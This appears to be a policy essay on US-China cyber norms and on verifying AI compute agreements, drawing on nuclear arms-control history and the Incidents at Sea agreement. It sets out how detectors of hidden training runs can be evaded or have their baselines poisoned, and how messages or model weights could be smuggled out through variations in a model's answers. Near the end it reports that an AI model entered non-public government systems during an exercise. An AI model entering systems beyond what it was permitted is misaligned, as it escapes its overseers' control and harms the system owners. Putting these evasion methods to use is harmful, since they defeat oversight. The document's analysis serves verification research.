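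The UN norms are broader and weaker than the US-China agreement. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms, including one against knowingly damaging infrastructure that serves the public. Obama and Xi welcomed the experts' report at their summit. The General Assembly called on states to follow it on 23 December 2015, and on the same day hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021, so they remain formally in place, but they barely address an intruder who gets into a power grid and waits, as Volt Typhoon did.

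In 2021 a criminal gang forced a major American fuel pipeline to shut down. Shortly afterwards, at a summit in Geneva in June, Joe Biden gave Putin a list of 16 sectors that Russian hackers should leave alone. It was the US government's standard list of critical infrastructure, which includes shopping centres and hotels as well as dams and power stations, so it covered a large part of the economy. Putin made no public promise to respect it. Weeks later REvil, a Russian-speaking gang, attacked as many as 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya. In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 people it accused of belonging to REvil, but the invasion of Ukraine the next month ended this cooperation.

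Of these arrangements, only the 2015 agreement coincided with a large, measured change in a rival's behaviour. It also had the clearest penalty attached.

### What this means for promises about AI-run hacking

Intent would also be hard to establish under a promise about AI-run hacking modelled on the 2015 agreement, and probably harder than under that agreement. The same stolen AI model could help a Chinese company sell software, help the armed forces plan operations and help hackers find new flaws. Investigators could not tell which use the thief intended.

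The phrase "knowingly support" would also be a bigger loophole. FDD's *Chinese 'Cyber Mercenaries' Targeted U.S. Government Networks* (2025) describes US charges against 12 Chinese nationals and a company. China's Ministry of State Security allegedly paid the company's hackers for successful break-ins. A ministry that pays for results doesn't need to know much about how its suppliers got them, and tools such as Artex let many more people become suppliers.

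Measuring compliance would also be harder. FireEye tracked 72 groups and found 262 intrusions in more than three years. QTFY alone, without AI agents, took data from more than 262 organisations in one month of 2024. With so many intrusions, even a real reduction might not be noticeable for a long time.

A promise about targets would avoid some of these problems. If both governments agreed not to send AI agents into the control systems of power grids or hospitals, a victim could tell which systems intruders had entered without knowing why. A ban on using AI for hacking would be much weaker, because a victim often can't tell whether a person or an agent typed the commands. Either promise would still need enforcement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* argues that a victim may discover a violation long after it happened, then have to convince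 others that it occurred and find a proportionate response. Washington could offer something Beijing wants, such as easier access to chips, and take it away after a violation. But in 2018 it chose not to use a penalty it had ready, because it wanted something else from China more.

### Maurer's reply to the sceptics

The historian John Maurer thinks this sort of pessimism is premature. In *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018), he recalls that controlling nuclear weapons looked just as hopeless in 1945 and 1946. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946 on the assumption that only an international authority with power over the world's uranium could stop cheating. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and some observers concluded that arms control would never work.

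Governments then spent decades making the problem easier. Scientists improved the seismographs that detect underground explosions, and in 1958 American and Soviet experts worked out how to use them to decide where inspectors should look. The United States also had to establish that satellites could legally pass over other countries. When the Soviet Union's Sputnik flew over America in 1957, Washington deliberately made no formal objection, because it wanted the same right for its own spy satellites. Maurer argues that this progress came from people building technology, organisations and rules, not from the nature of nuclear weapons, and that people might do the same again.

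Maurer admits that solutions for cyberspace may not exist. The comparison with nuclear testing is weak because a nuclear explosion inevitably shakes the ground, while a careful intruder may leave no trace that an outsider can see. Security companies are the closest equivalent to seismographs. FireEye's count showed a 90% fall, but it was too crude to establish who had caused the fall or whether the remaining thefts broke the agreement.

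Maurer's history also moved slowly. The ABM Treaty came 26 years after the Baruch Plan, and negotiators on AI probably have far less time.

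## Can compliance with an AI agreement be checked while each side hacks the other?

The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking gave neither government a way to check the other's compliance, so the best evidence came from a security company that counted break-ins among its own customers. A limit on AI training should be easier to check, because training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But much of the evidence would be stored on computers that the other side is trying to hack. Hackers could steal or falsify that evidence. They could also gather evidence of their own, as spy satellites did during the Cold War.

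### An agreement to declare large training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement in enough detail to show where the difficulties lie. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation on the chips the agreement covers. The agreement would ban undeclared runs above that amount. Neither country would have to stop or slow down, but each would get some warning of what the other was building.

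National law would require AI developers, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow set of these records and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for supervised access to a site. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

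Daley assumes that both governments value warning more than secrecy. That is plausible if neither expects a short lead in AI to become permanent. A government that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to join an agreement, and better monitoring wouldn't change that. Bessent's view that American labs must stay ahead for safety suggests that Washington may not meet this condition yet.

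Daley doesn't propose a number for the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them would prohibit training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Domestic rules have used similar figures. The European Union imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and an American order required reports above 10^26 until the government rescinded it in January 2025. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing rule includes an independent technical way to check what developers report.

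### Chips and buildings

Monitors would first need to know where the chips are. New ones are fairly easy to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, only three companies make the fast memory they need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips. Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

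Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, needs cooling towers or large chillers that look unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study of sites that weren't deliberately hidden. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that tried could conceivably hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

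A lower threshold gives monitors less time to find a hidden site before it reaches the limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips run at a third of that speed, a site with 10,000 of them would need roughly a year to reach 10^26 operations, but only about five weeks to reach 10^25.

A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites linked through the internet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours strict international limits on AI. Its *Summary* (2026) of papers by its own researchers describes simulations in which a developer could pass 10^26 operations with less than $4 billion of hardware, at sites too small to trigger monitoring. Few organisations could spend that much, but the Chinese and American governments easily could.

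A full inventory of chips would help each government check whether the other had declared its training runs. It would also reveal how much computing power the rival could mobilise in a crisis, where its bottlenecks were and which sites served its armed forces. A government could use that information to choose targets for hacking or bombing.

### Power, usage records and attestations

After finding a data centre, monitors have to work out what its chips are doing. One option is to measure the data centre's electricity use from outside, with a meter that the operator's software can't alter. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to test how much hidden work such a meter could miss.

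The difficulty is that an operation doesn't cost a fixed amount of energy. A chip uses about 25 times as much energy on the most expensive operations in their tests, which handle high-precision numbers, as on the cheapest. An operator can therefore do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work, and the total on the meter still looks honest. The most work it could hide, as a share of what the machine could do if it spent all its time on declared work, is the smaller of these two amounts:

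- the energy limit, h × (r₁ − r₀) ÷ c + b
- the time limit, (1 − h) × g

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses at most r₁ and at least r₀ of energy, and a hidden one uses at least c. The term b accounts for energy the operator can free up by changing how the machine idles, and g is how much faster the chip runs hidden operations than declared ones.

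On the A100, r₁ was 2.19 picojoules, r₀ was 1.10 and c was 0.51, which makes b about 0.26, and g is 2. The worst case is when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. The energy limit is then 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16, and the time limit is 0.58 × 2 = 1.16. The meter therefore couldn't rule out hidden work of up to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. This can exceed 100% because the hidden work uses a simpler number format that the chip handles twice as fast.

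This is an upper limit that a real operator might not be able to reach, but the researchers did construct a schedule that hid at least 41%. They could lower the limit to about 6% only by giving the monitors much more access, including the ability to repeat the declared work themselves under conditions they could observe.

A meter may be better at recognising the type of work than at measuring the amount. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip idled or ran a finished model. A program that learned only from these recordings then looked for anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, even when the training was disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically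 within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. These very good results come from one chip and a small model, and Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusted its disguise to beat the detector.

Monitors could also use readings that the chips produce anyway, such as temperature, memory use and power draw. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without seeing the AI model or its data. It averaged about 95% against disguises it hadn't seen before, not counting those by attackers who had studied the program. It caught almost all training that used several chips at once, which is how developers train large models.

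The most precise evidence would come from attestations, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it has run, using a secret key stored inside it. In principle, chips could attest that a run stayed below the threshold without revealing anything else.

| What monitors observe | What it shows about compliance | What else it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and satellite images | Where a large run could take place | Total computing power, bottlenecks and military sites | Small or hidden sites |
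| Electricity | Whether the activity fits the declaration | When a site is busy, and possibly a model's design | Energy per operation varies widely |
| Usage records | Whether chips are training a model | The pace of development, and breakdowns | The operator or a hacker can forge them |
| Attestations | Which software ran | The timing of experiments | Physical attacks on the chip |

Measurements that seem harmless can give away secrets. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out the structure of an AI model from the magnetic field around a chip. A probe that can recognise forbidden training can presumably also pick up some information about a model's structure.

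### What does transparency cost?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think this problem helps explain why arms control is so rare. Lamberth and Scharre, in their 2023 article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, quote their argument that transparency "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that a rival could exploit in an arms race or a war. A state may therefore refuse any access revealing enough to prove its compliance. This trade-off between proof and secrecy is harshest when satellites aren't enough and inspectors must enter places where forbidden and permitted work go on side by side.

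Vaynman and Tristan Volpe also ask whether an outsider can distinguish the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the civilian economy. As Daley summarises their comparison, missile silos are easy to monitor by both tests, while a fermenter that can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons is very hard to monitor. Data centres are somewhere in between, because they are easy to see but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military planners.

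A compute threshold avoids part of this problem because it counts computation whatever the purpose, so monitors wouldn't have to decide whether a model was for the army or for a chatbot. But they might still see the army's work while counting, and a government could refuse access for that reason alone.

Suppose a country that cheats gains 6 if nobody notices and loses 14 if the other side catches it. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If p is the chance of detection, the country gains on average from cheating when 6 × (1 − p) is larger than 14 × p, or when p is below 6 ÷ 20, which is 30%. Monitoring must therefore catch more than 30% of violations to deter cheating.

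Suppose the agreement is worth 10 to each country, and monitoring good enough to pass the 30% mark exposes secrets worth 4. Each country still gains 6 overall. If hackers can reach the monitors' records, however, the loss from exposed secrets might rise to 11, leaving the country 1 worse off than with no agreement. Its government would then have a good reason to refuse or withdraw, even though nobody had cheated and the monitoring worked as well as before.

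The 30% figure also depends on the size of the punishment. If governments expect to lose only 7 when caught, because the other side usually has something else it wants from them, the detection rate must exceed 6 ÷ 13, or about 46%. Such a weak punishment is plausible, since Washington held back sanctions in 2018 to protect its trade talks.

### Three ways that hacking matters

A joint secretariat would hold information about both countries' chips, sites and training schedules, which would make it one of the world's most attractive targets for theft. After the recent breach at the CIA, there is little reason to think that a new international body could keep hackers out. Daley points out that the damage from a theft also grows over time. A rival could combine routine records of chip use with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications, and future AI systems may infer more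 from the stolen files than anyone can today.

Hackers could also steal the monitoring software. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by letting the evader study their detector. The evader could, for example, run training only while a copy of the detector classified it as safe. Such tactics evaded the existing detector up to 94% of the time. After the researchers retrained it on some of these attacks, it caught between 43% and 87% of the attacks left out of the retraining. They call an evader's access to the detector a "disaster scenario for governance" because it is equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator, but it is closer to the normal case between two states that hack each other every day.

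The inspected country has the most obvious motive to forge records, since forgery could hide a violation. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the operator can't tamper with the chips' readings or send false ones to the monitors. Without special hardware, an operator who controls the software could report made-up numbers.

Kimpson's detector learns what permitted work looks like from recordings on the operator's own chips, so an operator could also corrupt this baseline by secretly running some training during the recording. When 18 samples of such training, a minute and a half in total, were added to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training. A simple check wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the detector still caught training that nobody had tried to hide.

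Outsiders might forge records too. A hacker who wanted to wreck the agreement could plant signs of an undeclared run in a Chinese data centre's files for the secretariat to find. Malicious software can feed false readings to a machine's operators, as Stuxnet did. And after any known intrusion, a government caught cheating could claim that hackers had forged the evidence.

A government doesn't have to rely on what its rival hands over, because it can also gather evidence by hacking. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that two include cyber or signals intelligence as a way to find hidden sites, but didn't estimate how well it would work. Hackers might find evidence of a secret data centre that satellites had missed in an electricity company's bills, a supplier's invoices or engineers' messages.

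Suppose, in the invented example, that forged records cut the monitors' chance of detecting a violation from 45% to 25%, which makes cheating worthwhile again. If the other country's spying adds a separate 10% chance of detection, the chance that both fail is 0.75 × 0.90, or 67.5%. The overall detection rate is then 32.5%, just above the 30% needed to deter cheating. Hacking can therefore help preserve an agreement as well as threaten it.

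Evidence from hacking is awkward to use, though. As in the Cold War, a government that reveals what it knows may lose its source. A hacker could also have planted the file they claim to have found, so other countries would have reason to doubt it. Such evidence would probably be most useful in private, to help a government decide where to ask for an inspection.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's main worry is that better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. The argument runs as follows:

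1. A government fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts the data it provides.
2. With less data, the rival government becomes less sure that the first one is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks mean more access, which increases the original fear.

AI speeds up the loop because software that can spot a forbidden training run in sparse data can also find secrets in that data, so a government may respond to a better detector by sharing less. A single hack of the secretariat could start the loop at any time, because it would suggest to both governments that their fears were justified.

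For the third step, Daley relies on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable and scientists only narrow the range. During the test ban talks, experts knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a large cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to do in secret, and both had some scientific support. Daley expects the same quarrel over AI, with opponents presenting every conceivable trick as proof that the agreement can't be verified.

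The argument is persuasive, but it rests on reasoning and a few historical cases, and nobody has measured the size of the effect. The Cold War also suggests that the loop can end in a narrower agreement rather than none. In 1963 the superpowers settled for banning the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance.

The equivalent for AI would be to set the threshold so high that only a site visible from space could cross it in a reasonable time. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis supports this approach, because finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. But a high threshold covers fewer training runs, and it becomes less useful as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computation. Daley also notes that a finished model can gain new abilities by using more computation when it answers questions, with no new training run to declare.

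### Can monitors learn less and know more?

The most direct way to weaken the loop is to reduce what monitoring reveals. Daley calls this filterability, and wants the inspected country to be able to confirm for itself what monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley cites research that measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has yet demonstrated this for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

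*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a promising design that uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can practically recover the data from it, and changing the data even slightly produces a different hash. A device on the cables into and out of a data centre would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the monitors. Later, the monitors would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would rerun the declared work. With 3,200 random checks, monitors would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in a thousand.

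The design also uses passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, to let each side watch what the device sends, so neither has to trust a processor made by the other. This matters when both countries' spies have a strong incentive to sabotage or bug the equipment.

Hashes would solve much of the theft problem at the secretariat, because a thief would get only fingerprints that are useless without the data. They would also make forgery easier to detect, since altered records would no longer match their hashes. But the operator would have to store the original data for as long as the agreement required, and for a company that sells access to a chatbot, that includes its customers' conversations. Hackers could attack that huge archive instead.

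Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet built the device, and it would work only if the data centre had no other link to the outside world. An operator could also hide messages in the small random variations of an AI model's answers. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, these variations could carry about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a very large model in less than three days. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that monitors who know an operator's exact setup can reproduce a model's answers perfectly, even on different hardware. Monitors could then treat any deviation as suspicious, which may leave an operator much less room to hide messages. This works for finished models answering questions, and doesn't by itself verify a training run.

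The two governments could also avoid sharing a computer. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system in which each side brings machines it trusts, both rerun the declared work, and they compare the results confidentially. Cankaya intends the system for existing data centres, so governments wouldn't have to wait for new chips.

That advantage matters because the security features in today's chips are not good enough. In 2025 academic researchers revealed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a computer's processor and its memory. According to SecurityWeek, it can extract the keys behind attestations, including those that protect AI work on Nvidia chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the weakness to memory encryption that always scrambles the same data at the same address in the same way, and concludes that waiting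 for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic as of 2026.

These attacks need physical access to the machine, which the operator has and a remote hacker does not. Attestation therefore protects better against a foreign intruder than against the government whose compliance is in question. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods similarly warns that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. For now, using sensors outside the chip and rerunning calculations look more reliable than trusting a chip's signed statement about itself.

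Joint testing could help with the political half of the loop. Daley wants experts from both countries to find out what each monitoring system can detect, how fast it works and what it leaks, before governments commit themselves to positions. Some results would stay secret so that the tests didn't show states how to cheat. The nuclear test ban offers a good precedent, since international experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of its monitoring system. AI development won't pause for 20 years, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin as separate national exercises.

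The United States and China might accept joint research on verification sooner than inspectors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) judges verification research one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation, partly because American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification during the Cold War. It also warns that a partner could place a backdoor in anything the two sides build together. Using separate equipment and publishing the designs would reduce that risk.

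Even a technically excellent system could fail if detection or response comes too late. Daley notes that a regime that discovers a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Kimpson's probe reacts in seconds, but a government would then need to confirm the alarm, request access and decide on a response while the run continued. The government would probably need to agree on those steps, and on mild early penalties such as extra inspections, before the first alarm.

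### Promises with no compute signature

The commitments that Washington and Beijing have actually made are much harder to check than a compute threshold. A strike that an officer approved and one that software launched alone may use the same drone, the same model and almost the same amount of computation, so metering a data centre would not distinguish them.

Nuclear inspectors could often measure something physical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, though the two looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent measurement yet. Researchers who study a model's internal workings can't produce evidence that all experts would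 accept, and even perfect knowledge of a model wouldn't reveal who launches a weapon.

Lamberth and Scharre suggested limiting features that outsiders can see, such as a drone's size, weight, payload or behavior. That could work for a ban on a type of weapon. It would do little to check a promise to require human approval, because an army could change its approval rules overnight with a software update. A weapon that responds within a fraction of a second is probably acting without human approval, but an observer would usually learn this only in battle.

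An armed force could record who approved each strike, send the other side a hash of the record at the time, and open selected records after a dispute. This would prove that the record existed when the strike took place and hadn't been changed since. It wouldn't prove that the officer had time to think. A rival could also tell from the number and timing of the hashes how fast the army was fighting, which few commanders would accept in wartime.

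People who work inside the system are a better source. MIRI's summary of its workshop papers singles out whistleblower protection as a way to check limits on AI research, and one that governments could introduce without new technology. The same protection would help check a promise to require human approval, since operators know whether anyone asks for their consent. But both countries punish people who leak military secrets, so an agreement would need an exception that neither military would like. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme years after it had begun.

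Hackers inside a command system could get the most direct evidence, but the victim could easily mistake them for saboteurs. Promises of human approval therefore depend mostly on whether governments want to keep them anyway. In the illustrative example, the detection rate has to exceed 30% because cheating gains 6. If cheating gained nothing, no detection would be needed. The Lima commitment may come close to that case, since it's hard to see what an American or Chinese leader would gain by letting a program decide to start a nuclear war. But an army whose enemy is jamming its radio links gains a great deal by letting drones choose targets on their own, so a promise of human involvement in strikes most needs checking, and at present almost nobody outside the army could check it.

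## Which provisions would keep cyber incidents from ending an AI agreement?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agreement faces 20 serious cyber incidents a year, and that each has an independent 1% chance of ending it. The agreement would have about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of surviving any one year, and half of such agreements would end within about 3.5 years. If better handling cut the risk to 0.1% per incident, it would take about 35 years for half to end. Halving the number of incidents without handling them better would extend the 3.5 years only to about 7.

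How long an AI agreement lasts depends on how governments handle cyber incidents as well as on how many there are. This matters because no clause is likely to make hacking ten times rarer.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, though, because each incident would carry more risk during a crisis over Taiwan than in a quiet year. Suppose each incident has a 0.1% chance of ending the agreement in nine quiet years and a 5% chance in a tenth year, when there is a crisis. About one agreement in six would end during the quiet years, and almost two-thirds of the rest would end in the crisis year. Provisions have to work in the crisis year, when officials will be least inclined to use them.

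### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft routinely harassed each other at sea by bumping hulls, flying low over decks and staging mock attacks, often while one side followed the other to spy on it. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard the bomber, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

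Washington proposed talks that year, and Moscow accepted in 1970. Naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions, partly because they kept the talks away from political attention, according to Smith in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. In the main dispute, writes Moss, a historian, for the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans wanted general rules of conduct. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question. The two countries signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, at the Moscow summit that also produced the ABM Treaty.

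The Federation of American Scientists summarises its main rules:

- Ships that follow the other side's ships to watch them must keep a safe distance.
- Neither side may simulate attacks on the other's ships or aircraft, launch objects at its ships or shine lights at their bridges.
- Each side must give notice, usually three to five days ahead, of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.
- Naval attachés in the two capitals pass on information about incidents, and delegations meet every year to review how the agreement is working.

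The agreement regulated how spying ships behaved but didn't ban spying or reduce either fleet. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to protect civilian ships.

Incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to figures Pedrozo cites. During the 1973 Middle East war, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Relations between the superpowers were improving in those years, so the agreement wasn't the only cause.

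The delegations got on well from the start because of an exchange about lost luggage, which Winkler (2016) describes in *Trust Began with a Lie*. At the first annual review, in Washington in 1973, Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel told the American team to take no interest in secrets because "we are not on any intelligence missions". An airline then lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. For the rest of the visit, Alekseyev told people what an honest man Weinel was.

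A harder test came in April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States had sent the USS Harlan County to the Barents Sea to observe Soviet exercises, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations of the agreement in eight days. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) reports that M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against this because the Soviets might claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and demand a new one, and because the review was the place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow but turned down the lavish social programme, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

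In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy then tried to disrupt American and Japanese recovery work at sea. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped. A member of the US delegation thought the Soviet navy cared about the agreement because it gave the navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which set it apart from the other Soviet services. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1983 that some kinds of Soviet harassment had ended after Americans raised them at a review, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint.

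The agreement has been less effective since Russia's first attack on Ukraine in 2014. Russian aircraft have made many dangerous passes, and Moss mentions gaps of several years between reviews. The two navies still met in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021), and neither government has withdrawn.

Winkler's book lists more than 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies, according to Bogart's (2018) review. If each of 300 incidents had carried a 1% risk of ending the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, the agreement would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting. This calculation is rough because some of the incidents involved China's navy, and China isn't a party. But it suggests that the US and Soviet (later Russian) navies kept the risk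 per incident well below 1%.

### Why the model travelled badly to China

Rules for ships might not work for networks, most obviously because a captain can see which ship is cutting across the bow, while the victim of a hack may need weeks to find out who did it. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who advised on maritime talks with China, thought the 1972 model wouldn't work with Beijing even at sea.

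Pedrozo's best argument is that an agreement between navies wouldn't bind proxies. Chinese civilian agencies carried out most of the harassment of American ships near China between 2005 and 2009. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels forced the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable to make an emergency stop. Washington and Beijing also disagree about whether foreign forces may gather intelligence off another country's coast beyond its territorial waters, whereas Washington and Moscow both wanted free access to the oceans. Pedrozo also argued that the Chinese navy wasn't America's equal and that an agreement would flatter it. That was reasonable in 2012, but the argument is weaker now because China has since built the world's largest navy by number of ships.

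Proxies are a bigger problem in hacking. The Ministry of State Security and its contractors do much of China's hacking, so an AI agreement between the two armed forces would leave out some of the most important people. Negotiators could make each state responsible for violations by anyone acting on its instructions, and include intelligence officials in the delegations, whatever titles they use.

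The United States and China signed a maritime agreement in 1998 that borrowed many provisions from the 1972 agreement, including annual talks, according to a second article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Three years later, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane off Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. China held the American crew for 11 days, until the US ambassador negotiated their release. The two sides held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement that September, five months after the collision. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* dismisses the agreement as little more than one "to talk about talking".

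The AI dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 resemble the 1998 agreement more than the 1972 one. They provide for meetings and messages, but neither government has published any rules of conduct that officials could accuse each other of breaking.

### Limiting what states do instead of what they have

The 1972 agreement is an early example of what Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, call behavioural arms control. They define it as informal initiatives that reduce military risks by addressing actions that could lead to escalation, rather than weapons. Governments can use parallel declarations, which no parliament has to ratify, as Washington and Moscow did when they cut their short-range nuclear weapons at the end of the Cold War.

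Kühn and Williams think this approach suits China, which rejects verifiable limits on its nuclear forces but takes part in more than a dozen multilateral arms control regimes. They admit that powerful states tend to define responsible behaviour in their own favour. By the end of 2023, almost 50 states had endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but China had not. A bilateral agreement would reduce this problem because Beijing would help write the rules.

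Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, also wants to restrain the most destabilising uses of new technology without limiting its development. Informal commitments are quick to negotiate and easy to adapt, but they rarely include verification, and states can easily reverse or ignore them.

Some critics reject AI agreements altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that states can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see. They add that China would cheat while American companies obeyed the law, and that a country that is behind gains from slowing everyone else down. They want Washington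 instead to deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

The point about counting is strongest against a cap on training, but even there it is overstated, since Epoch AI has already traced most of the world's frontier chips to their owners. The alternative, American export controls, also depends on tracking chips, and Dodge and Hochberg describe smugglers and cloud services that get around those controls. If Washington can track chips well enough to keep them from China, monitors could probably track them well enough to catch a very large secret project. But export controls can still be useful when they partly fail, whereas an agreement loses its value once either side thinks the other is getting away with too much.

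Counting weapons or chips hardly matters for rules of conduct. A duty to answer an alert doesn't depend on how many chips China has, just as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement didn't depend on how many destroyers the Soviets had. Nor would a state gain a hidden lead by ignoring an alert, because the other side would notice at once. Cheating is a more serious concern for a promise to stay out of nuclear command systems, because a secret foothold there could be decisive in a war.

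Dodge and Hochberg also claim that China strongly prefers arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. China did propose a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, which they see as a bid to write the rules. But the September 2026 proposal for an alert system came from Washington, and Beijing at first didn't say whether it would accept.

### An incident channel with agreed thresholds

Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Under it, each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Later that week, the two leaders agreed to create a channel but did not agree on what it should carry.

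A notification provision would work best for accidents. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI has said one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's server, Beijing would have seen American software breaking into its government. A prompt and truthful call could have prevented a misunderstanding, and Washington would have had little reason to hide the facts. EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond, so one could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

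The nearest precedent is the practice of announcing missile launches in advance. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) finds that modest, clearly defined agreements of this kind between two states have lasted well. But AI incidents are harder to define than missile launches and are often secret, whereas announcing a launch reveals little because a rival's early-warning satellites would detect it anyway.

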